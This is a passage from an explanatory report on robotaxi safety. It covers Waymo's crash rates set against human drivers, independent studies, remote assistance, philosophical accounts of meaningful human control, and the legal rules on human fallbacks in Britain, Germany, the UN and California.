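| Crash that sets off an airbag | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. They include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was to blame.

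Waymo's researchers estimate the human figures from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they assume that 32 percent are never reported to the police and raise the human figure accordingly. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

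Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle in front.

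The 95 percent figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. If the human crash rate used for comparison is exact, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 percent. The June update, Waymo (2026), reported a 94 percent reduction over 220 million miles, which also implies three crashes. The figure has risen since then because the cars drove another 50 million miles without a fourth such crash.

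Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report. The total is only three, so even a few unknowns could matter. If three of the unknowns were serious crashes, the reduction would be about 90 percent, which is still large.

#### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. People have died in crashes involving its driverless cars, though. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a car with no human on board. A speeding driver ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo.

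The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to let a pedestrian cross before it turned right. Another car struck the rider less than a second later and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and confirms that the automated system was driving. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

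According to the published descriptions, other drivers set off all three crashes. But leaving such crashes out would make the comparison unfair, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on similar roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is a better comparison than the national rate of 1.2, which counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. At the rate of 2.2, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in at least two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6 percent of the time. If one more fatal crash has gone uncounted, the chance of a record that good rises to about 15 percent. The record suggests, but doesn't yet prove, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes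 per mile than human drivers.

### Do outsiders find the same?

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method from Waymo's. They had to pick out the robotaxi crashes that resembled those in police files, because driverless companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while people often don't report real crashes.

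They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then discarded those that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or happened with the automated system off. For each of the remaining 736, the three authors read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel.

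These judgments are subjective, but the researchers could check them against the federal records, which mention police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes rated "yes" and 16 percent of those rated "no".

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in four cities by then. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). The 81 percent excludes seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72 percent.

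The same study shows that small samples can mislead. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's newer and larger dataset, both rates are clearly lower than the human rates.

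The two studies compare Waymo's cars with very different human crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS puts the rate at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is sensible, since crowded streets are more dangerous for everyone. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is about 90 percent lower than its estimate for human drivers and about 47 percent lower than the IIHS figure.

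Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. Unlike the IIHS study, this one was not independent, because Waymo took part in it.

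None of this compares Waymo directly with sober, attentive drivers. But to match Waymo, they would have to get into injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver. If they crash at 56 percent of the average rate, as in the earlier example, Waymo would still have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes than they do. Waymo therefore probably meets the stricter standard too, on the surface streets of these five cities.

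### What do crash counts leave out?

Whether Waymo meets the other two standards is much more doubtful, and crash counts can't show whether it does, because they don't include blocked ambulances or illegally passed school buses. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour may have contributed. This is reasonable because police data leave out such vehicles too, but it means the comparison can't show whether Waymos cause harm in this way more often than human drivers do.

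Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the car, and OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage, mentions test drivers injured this way. If Waymos often braked suddenly in traffic, other drivers should be running into them unusually often. The IIHS study instead found 40 percent fewer two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, though the interval just includes no difference.

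Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, since it covers only surface streets. Its 271 million miles were therefore not a good argument against California's freeway ban, because a low crash rate at city speeds is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a closed lane at 65 mph.

The injury figures also look better because some of the cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of crashes involving occupied cars. Airbags can go off whether or not anyone is on board, so the 82 percent fall in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars are not the main reason for the lower injury figures.

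Those empty miles still expose other people to risk. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. If that held everywhere, the car would drive almost two miles for each mile it carried someone, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger trip would be roughly two-thirds instead of 82 percent. The two-thirds figure applies to someone who would otherwise have driven their own car. The adjustment would be smaller for someone who would have taken a taxi, because human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

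### How do the other fleets compare?

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders know about the other companies' crashes, but not how many miles their cars drove.

Zoox reported 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024, and the researchers thought a person might have reported ten of them to the police. Whether ten is a good result depends on how far the cars drove, since it would be good over 20 million miles but terrible over 500,000.

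Based on Waymo's estimate for the cities where it operates, human drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over the 380,000 miles Tesla's cars have driven unsupervised, so even a perfect record would have told us very little. Tesla has more than 20 crash reports, but we can't use them to calculate a crash rate for unsupervised driving because some involve cars with an employee at the wheel.

In 2023, Cruise gave its total mileage as just over five million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported, or roughly eight per million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28, and the human rate in the San Francisco area was 2.4. Cruise's cars drove mostly on dense city streets, where people also crash more often, and the mileage may not match the crashes exactly. Even so, the gap between the two companies is a reason not to credit driverless cars in general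 with Waymo's results.

China's robotaxi operators, such as Baidu and Pony.ai, have driven large distances, but China has no public record of individual crashes, like the American one, to compare with their mileage. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether these companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

### Is it the car's record or its helpers'?

Waymo's figures measure the results of its whole operation. The software does the driving, but the company also chooses the streets, decides when to suspend service, maintains the sensors and employs people to respond to the car's requests for help. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely.

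This combined record is the one that matters to a passenger or a pedestrian. But if a car's judgment must be reliable by itself, the record is not enough to show that it is, because remote agents may have made some of the good decisions.

Remote agents are too slow to help when another driver runs a red light, so Waymo's low number of intersection crashes is probably due almost entirely to the car itself. The car's contribution is less certain in slower situations, such as a blocked lane or an unclear signal, because an agent may remove a danger long before it becomes an emergency.

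It is hard for outsiders to put an upper limit on how much the helpers contribute to safety, because Waymo has not disclosed how often they reply to the cars. If the car alone were no safer than human drivers, the helpers would have had to prevent all 841 injury crashes that Waymo has avoided. If they replied once every 1,000 miles, they would have given about 271,000 replies, and one in every 320 would have to have prevented an injury crash. That is hard to believe, since many requests are as minor as checking whether a car is clean. If they replied once every ten miles, the figure would be only one in 32,000, which is much harder to rule out from the numbers alone.

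"The car alone" can also mean either a car that waits when its questions go unanswered or one that acts on its own best guess. Without helpers, a car that waits would mostly cause traffic jams, as happened during San Francisco's power cut, while one that guesses might cause crashes. In a few cases the car would do better without them, as it would have at the school bus in Austin.

Companies could separate the two contributions without putting anyone at risk. The software would record its own answer to each question before it received the agent's. Engineers would then use the recordings to work out which was right. For 10,000 requests, the results might look like this:

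| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car right | 9,000 | 60 |
| Car wrong | 900 | 40 |

In this invented example, the car would make 940 mistakes by itself and 100 if it always followed the agents. The agents correct it 900 times and mislead it 60 times. Engineers could then simulate the 960 disagreements to estimate how many would have led to a crash, as Waymo did in 2020 for the times when its test operators took over.

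Some of the data already exists. Interiano says Aurora records every remote session from the moment a specialist opens the software. May Mobility told Markey that figures on remote help could mislead because companies have no standard way to count it, but the lack of a standard is a good reason for regulators to set one.

Federal crash data don't yet separate remote driving from remote assistance. The records that Teoh and colleagues used list Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator, although they use remote assistance, and list Cruise's as having a remote operator. The researchers want the regulator to distinguish the two kinds of help, record who or what was driving just before impact, and require every company to report its mileage by month and place. These changes would allow fair comparisons between fleets and reveal more about crashes in which a remote person took part, but the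 data still wouldn't show how many crashes remote agents prevent, because prevented crashes aren't reported.

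## Why keep a human in the loop, and when does that human make a difference?

Nobody outside the companies can yet count the crashes that human helpers prevent, so the argument for keeping a person involved is based mainly on what people can do that software can't. The best-known defenders of this argument are two engineers, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, and the Teamsters, an American union whose members include lorry and delivery drivers.

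The Teamsters have called for a national rule requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, which Aurora's chief executive rejects, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025). Bloch, testifying to Congress for the union, asked for a looser rule mandating an "opportunity for human intervention" in commercial vehicles, which a remote operator might satisfy. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) expects robotaxis to need remote helpers through this decade and probably the next. Cummings wants tighter government oversight but thinks calling for a ban or even a pause would be irresponsible.

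### What can a person add?

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it. Unlike a driver's mistake, which affects one trip, a programmer's can go unnoticed in every car until the right conditions arise.

One of her examples is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar readings that located it correctly. No human driver watching the road would have made that mistake, though one looking at a phone might have hit the bus.

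A person who makes different mistakes from the software can be valuable even if they make far more of them. If the software misses one hazard in 10,000, the person misses one in ten, and their misses are unrelated, the person will catch 90 percent of the hazards the software misses. Together they will miss only one in 100,000. The benefit shrinks if the same conditions cause both to miss hazards, as thick fog might.

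People also seem better at improvising. After the Waymo blocked an ambulance near the mass shooting in Austin, Koopman told Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) that although humans are imperfect drivers, "they have an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". He thinks machine learning is at its worst in such situations, because the software can assign high confidence to its interpretation of a scene unlike anything in its training. Cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete, apparently because the markings around it did not look enough like the examples used to train the software.

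Cummings agrees, writing that "what these systems lack is judgment in the face of uncertainty". Some of her evidence is now out of date. She wrote in 2023, when Cruise was still operating, that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figures for Waymo suggest the opposite. But her complaint about emergency scenes still applies, since the federal regulator made a very similar complaint in July 2026.

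The Teamsters' best-known example is weaker because it describes a textbook hazard. Jack Maier, a UPS driver quoted in Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025), says he knows that when a ball rolls into the street, "a small child isn't far behind it". Engineers can train a car to slow down for this, just as researchers have trained models to expect hidden pedestrians. People have a clearer advantage in scenes that nobody thought to include in the training.

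Some choices on the road are moral ones, which is another argument for keeping a human in the loop. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a view from the debate about weapons that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a person's life or death, however good the technology. Applied to cars, this view would seem to require a person to decide what happens in the last second before a crash, which people cannot do.

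Engineers make most of a car's moral choices long before any emergency, when they decide how fast it should pass a school or how much room it should leave a cyclist. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, mentions an update that would make a vehicle extra cautious by giving it a low top speed and keeping it farther from other vehicles. The moral argument is therefore a good reason to give the public a say in such settings, but a poor reason for an emergency override.

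Another Teamsters member, Arthur Gufling, drives patients for a health centre in East Boston. He does a safety check before setting off and knows first aid. Better driving software would not replace that care, so his passengers may need someone on board even if that person never touches the controls.

The last argument is that somebody should be answerable when things go wrong. Waymo's help pages describe the car as "responsible for its own driving at all times". Koopman replies that "a car cannot be legally responsible for anything". He is right that people must ultimately be responsible, but they don't have to be able to steer the car. A company can answer for a car that none of its employees was watching.

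Critics of the Teamsters say that the union mainly wants to protect jobs. Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025) cites a contract that bars one freight company from using autonomous vehicles without a union driver. The union itself listed jobs alongside safety in a statement opposing new rules from California's motor vehicle department, and said that "there's no substitute for a human driver behind the wheel" (Teamsters, 2026). It later sued several state agencies over the rules for driverless lorries, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The companies have a financial interest too, and we can't tell from either side's motives whether a human would make the vehicle safer.

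### What is meaningful human control?

Diplomats and campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to provide one.

A person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything. Even a person with real power over a machine may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

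Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces stops them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first requirement, and someone who acts because they have been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from one person's mind to a combination of people and machines.

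The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. A system that gets the right answer most of the time can still fail this condition if it is responding to the wrong thing. The paper's example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

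A car could fail in the same way. If it slows down near schools only because its map marks them, it would drive at normal speed past the same schoolchildren when they visit a park.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be able to act at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

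The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. If a carmaker's engineers know the limits of their system but regard the driver as responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a "responsibility gap" and recommend closing it with better training and better laws.

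### Is a hand on the wheel enough?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that people can either drive themselves or switch to automated driving. They conclude that a hand on the wheel is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control.

They discuss a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have slowed down if he had braked in time, so in the everyday sense he could control it. But he also had a more general reason, to reach his destination safely, and the car did not respond to that. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry. It also could not tell that the driver was not going to step in, so it could not slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

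The paper arranges reasons on a scale by how directly they influence what the car does. The most direct are intentions to brake or steer now. Plans, such as getting home safely, are less direct, and a society's laws and values are less direct still. A car that obeys every movement of the wheel responds only to the most direct reasons.

People can control a car without a hand on the wheel, because their reasons can influence what it does in other ways. Passengers in an ordinary taxi choose where to go without choosing each turn, and lawmakers influence every car's speed by setting limits. More automation can increase human control if it helps the car do what people want. For example, automatic braking serves a sleeping driver's wish to stay alive.

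Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule for deciding between conflicting reasons: the car should follow the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their first example, Lucy is driving herself home in thick fog and does not see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car steers around it because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In the second, John reaches the same wreck and tries to drive past without stopping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home.

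Most people would probably say that John has lost control of his car, but under the theory the car is still under human control because it responds to the people who made the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't necessarily recommend such a car, and they note that a different rule could favour the driver. But the story shows that a car can meet the theory's standard for human control while the person inside has none. The theory alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether a passenger should have a stop button.

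They also consider the objection that a car would need to understand people's reasons and notice when those reasons conflict, which may be beyond the technology. They reply that the car does not have to do this alone, because the people, roads and rules around it are part of the system. For instance, a city could keep cars in separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with pedestrians.

This reply works for problems that planners can foresee. It is less convincing for the wildfire near Redwood City, where police sent drivers back the wrong way along a freeway. Nobody had designed the road for that, so either the car or someone able to direct it had to understand the officers.

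*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* raises another objection, arguing that the system must respond to reasons that justify an action and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. A car that speeds because its passenger is late responds to a human reason, but a bad one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so for them control is necessary but not sufficient. If the definition allows only good reasons, control means more, but people must agree on which reasons are good before they can say whether a car is under control.

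The same paper argues that the theory conflicts with moral views that give everyone the same reasons, including many forms of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. This is presumably because, if everyone has the same reason to prevent a crash, a car that responds to that reason is not under any particular person's control.

If the theory is right, a car with reliable enough judgment could meet the tracking condition with nobody on call. A car could also fail both conditions even with someone at the wheel. Whether a human adds anything depends on practical details, such as whether that person finds out about a problem in time.

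### Seven conditions for a useful human

The case against mere presence already gives three practical conditions, which are that the person needs enough information, real options and the ability to use them. The record of drivers and remote agents adds four more. To correct a car's mistake, a person must:

1. learn that there is a problem
2. have time to act
3. see enough of the scene
4. have the authority to change what the car does
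5. be competent to choose and carry out a better action
6. be available even when many cars need help at once
7. be unlikely to make the same mistake as the car.

If a person fails one condition, meeting the others usually doesn't help. Someone who met each of the seven conditions nine times out of ten, independently, would meet them all less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

Koopman warns that a confused car may not ask for help, in which case the human may not learn of the problem. A company can make this worse by rewarding its engineers for reducing the number of requests, because they may then build a car that fails to send one when it should.

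According to Koopman, ten seconds may be enough to take over on an empty road, but in an emergency a person may need 45 seconds or a minute. Takeover studies report much shorter times mainly because they measure only the first touch on the controls. In the World Economic Forum's *Can cars ever really be driverless?*, the psychologist Michael Nees says drivers can need up to 40 seconds to return to their normal driving. He still considers the driver the best fallback available, and suggests that cars hand back some of the driving at regular intervals to keep people engaged.

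A remote helper cannot feel a bump or tell which direction a siren is coming from, and may have a poor picture at night. Cummings told Axios about a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left at a light that was yellow in the video but had already turned red on the street. Koopman describes a San Francisco case where a remote assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt.

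*Authority.* At the Austin shooting, bystanders could see that the ambulance needed to get past, but the car did not respond to their shouts. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video, scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and, after nearly a minute, drove it away. The bystanders met several of the conditions before the officer arrived but had no authority over the car.

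*Competence.* Kröger and Brettin say that a remote operator helping a stranded car may have to work out what is happening inside and outside it, decide whether the fault has gone, and plan a way back into traffic, among other things. They think errors are likely, especially when a difficult task suddenly interrupts a quiet shift, although experience should reduce them. Even a competent operator can fail with poor equipment. Cummings says that some companies use video-game controllers to operate automated shuttle buses, and that confusion about which mode a vehicle was in contributed to a crash in Orlando.

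A helper who is available on a normal day may have a long queue of cars during a power cut, as happened in San Francisco.

A human backup is more useful when it makes different mistakes from the car. A remote agent who sees only the car's own camera images can fail for the same reason as the car, just as an identical backup part can. Dirt on the lens that hides a child from the car also hides the child from the agent.

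The table applies the test to the four people who might help.

| The human must | Supervising driver | Standby driver | Remote helper | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | Only while watching | Usually only if the car gives a warning | Usually only if the car sends a request | If awake and able to notice it |
| Have time | Often, while watching | With a long enough warning | Rarely, unless the car has stopped or can wait | Rarely before a crash, often in a slower emergency |
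| See enough | Yes | Yes, after looking up | Partly, through the car's cameras | Partly, through the windows |
| Have authority | Full control | Full control after taking over | Usually advice only | Usually a request to stop |
| Be competent | Licensed, but skills may fade | Licensed, but skills may fade | Trained, to varying standards | Not necessarily |
| Be available when many cars need help | Yes | Yes | Only with enough spare staff | Yes, if the car is occupied |
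| Make different mistakes | Mostly | Mostly | Less often, because of the shared cameras | Mostly |

Nobody in the table reliably meets all seven conditions. The supervising driver comes closest, but fails the first condition by looking away. The remote helper is probably most useful once the car has stopped somewhere reasonably safe and the problem will last for minutes. Koopman suspects that someone who steps in only occasionally may be able to help reliably only after the car has stabilised itself.

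Some cities may want a human who meets more of the conditions. Minneapolis is considering an ordinance that would put paid "safety monitors" in self-driving cars, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). A trained monitor with working controls would have the supervising driver's advantages, plus an employer who could enforce breaks and a phone ban.

The human monitor would still have to stay alert. Cummings and her colleagues measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says that brain activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, even though the participants were doing the driving.

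The monitor would also rarely have anything to prevent. Waymo's trained operators around Phoenix prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. At an average of 15 mph, driving that far takes 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The rate could be higher on busier streets or lower with today's software. A monitor might be useful more often for other tasks, such as moving the car out of an ambulance's way or helping a frail passenger to the door.

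### Can a human make the car less safe?

Adding a human to a self-driving car can make it less safe, because the human may override the car when it is right. This kind of mistake has happened in aviation. Pilots normally follow their collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, although they can override it. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the system on a Russian airliner signalled the crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane that was descending on its own system's instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

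A human with an override makes the car safer only if the errors it corrects outweigh the errors it introduces. Let *p* be the share of situations in which the car alone would be wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the human corrects, and *s* the share of the car's right decisions that the human spoils. The human reduces the number of errors if

p × c > (1 − p) × s.

If some errors do more harm than others, each side has to be multiplied by the average harm of its errors.

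The table uses invented figures to show what happens in 100,000 situations when a person corrects 80 percent of the car's errors and spoils only 0.5 percent of its right decisions.

| | Car's errors alone | Corrected by the human | Introduced by the human | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wrong 1% of the time, human reviews everything | 1,000 | 800 | 495 | 695 |
| Car wrong 0.1% of the time, human reviews everything | 100 | 80 | 500 | 520 |
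| Car wrong 0.1% of the time, human reviews 500 doubtful cases | 100 | 64 | 2 | 38 |

The human removes nearly a third of the less reliable car's errors but makes the better car's total five times worse. The better car makes few errors for the human to correct and nearly 100,000 right decisions that the human might wrongly override. The human does more harm than good once the car is wrong less often than about once in 160 situations. This problem is separate from the loss of attention that comes with a reliable car, since the human in the example is equally careful with both cars.

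In the last row, the car requests help in only 500 cases, which include 80 of its 100 errors. The human corrects 64 of these errors and spoils about two of the 420 right decisions. Doubtful cases are probably harder for people too, but even if the human spoiled 5 percent of the right decisions, 57 errors would remain instead of 100. A good override therefore depends heavily on how well the car recognises its doubtful cases. The human never sees the other 20 errors, which is the danger Koopman warns about.

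Whether the human helps also depends on which commands they can give. If they could only make the car stop or wait, most of the errors they introduced would be unnecessary delays. In the second row, they would then do more good than harm if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than about six times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. This is likely on a slow street but much less certain on a motorway.

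Under such a rule, the agent in Michigan could have kept the Waymo waiting at the school bus in Austin but could not have sent it past. But a car stuck at a dark traffic light may need someone to tell it to go. A company could require two agents to agree before releasing a car from a dangerous place. If each wrongly said "go" 2 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.04 percent of cases. The real figure would be higher because both would be looking at the same video.

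A human can also make a car less safe without doing anything, if engineers design the software to rely on that person. Uber did this when it programmed its test car in Tempe to delay hard braking.

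## What does the law require of the human fallback, and who answers when it fails?

Companies choose how much their cars rely on people, but lawmakers can limit that choice. Lawmakers can require that someone be reachable, specify what that person must be able to do, and decide whether the person or the company is responsible for a failure. The main legal systems differ a good deal on all three points.

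| Rules | Who must be available | What they must be able to do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, car with a "user-in-charge" | A person in the car | Take control on demand | By the end of a warning period long enough to prepare |
| Britain, car without one | A licensed company | Detect problems and respond | Left to later regulations |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor", usually remote | Approve or suggest manoeuvres, switch the system off | Without delay once the car has stopped |
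| UN, system with a fallback user | A person in the car | Resume driving when asked | After the system has checked that they are ready |
| UN, system without one | Nobody in the car | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California, driverless car | Remote staff | Stop the car and keep it stopped, follow first responders' instructions | Within 30 seconds of a first responder's call |
| China, fully automated taxi | One remote safety officer for at most three cars | Take over in an emergency | No set time |

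### Britain's two kinds of car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the absence of human supervision part of the definition of self-driving. A car passes the "self-driving test" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The car must also be acceptably safe and acceptably unlikely to break traffic law. A Tesla with a supervising driver therefore cannot count as self-driving in Britain, nor could a taxi if a remote employee watched the whole trip, ready to brake. A Waymo taxi probably could, because Waymo's agents answer queries from the car instead of watching it drive.

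The government must write its safety principles so that these cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the standard of the sober and attentive driver.

Some self-driving cars will have a standby driver, whom the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a *user-in-charge*. Suppose such a car enters fog on a motorway and signals its user, who is reading, to take control. The car has to keep driving safely and legally until the warning period ends, and if it speeds during that time, the user commits no offence. Under Part 2 of the act, the user loses this immunity when the period ends, so prosecutors can charge someone who keeps reading. But the car must also deal safely with a user who never responds, and if the offence happens because it failed to do that, the user keeps the immunity.

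The act also covers a user who takes over in time, but with the car already in danger. If the car drifted towards oncoming traffic before the takeover and a crash follows, the user is guilty of a driving offence only if their own driving after the takeover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The immunity covers how the car drives, but not the condition or qualifications of the person in the seat. A drunk user-in-charge could therefore face prosecution even if the car drove perfectly.

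A passenger in a car with no user-in-charge can be drunk or asleep, because a licensed operator has "general responsibility" for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. Koopman worried that a car that misreads its situation may never request help. Because the operator's duty includes detecting problems, it could not easily use the lack of a request as an excuse. Anyone who runs such a car without a licensed operator can be imprisoned for up to two years, or for life if the car kills someone. A passenger who could not reasonably have known that the operator was missing has a defence.

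A minister may also suspend a car's authorisation after a single traffic offence. The school district in Austin had no such power and could only ask Waymo to stop.

No court has yet tested most of these rules. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the act into effect in 2027. But the permit scheme for automated passenger services has already been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

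### A supervisor who approves manoeuvres

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas, provided a named human could reach each one. This *technical supervisor* does not have to watch the car continuously. When the car stops and cannot go on by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor checks and approves it or picks another from the car's list. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the car, and must contact the passengers without delay once the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

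According to Kröger and Brettin, the car can also request a suggested manoeuvre from the supervisor, which it carries out only if its own system accepts it. The supervisor and the system can therefore block each other. This protects people from a mistake by either one, but if the deadlock continues, the car stays where it is. Swiss law is stricter when the system cannot move the car out of a minimal risk condition. Only a driver who has come to the spot may then do so.

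Neither country's rules specify how the supervisor should choose between leaving a damaged car in a dangerous lane and moving it. Kröger and Brettin describe the supervisor's qualifications as detailed but the limits of the job as vague.

### The UN regulation

Most carmakers sell in many countries, so the common rules of the UN's vehicle standards forum may matter more to them than any national law. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

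The forum adopted the same technical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which lacks this recognition and leaves each country to write the rules into its own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that all the major car markets backed the rules under at least one of the two treaties. The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It is therefore unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027.

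*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that the regulation divides systems into two classes. Systems in the first class rely on a *fallback user*, who must resume driving when asked. The system must confirm that this person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe, controlled state if the user doesn't respond. Systems in the second class must work without a fallback user. Systems in both classes must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within their operating domain.

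The regulation is much less definite about people outside the car. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, "remote termination", according to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Under the proposal, the forum would distinguish between remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in a second version. Until it does, two countries could apply the same regulation and expect very different things of control room staff.

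### California's remote staff

California's rules on remote staff, rewritten in April 2026, are the most detailed and set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial services as well as test cars.

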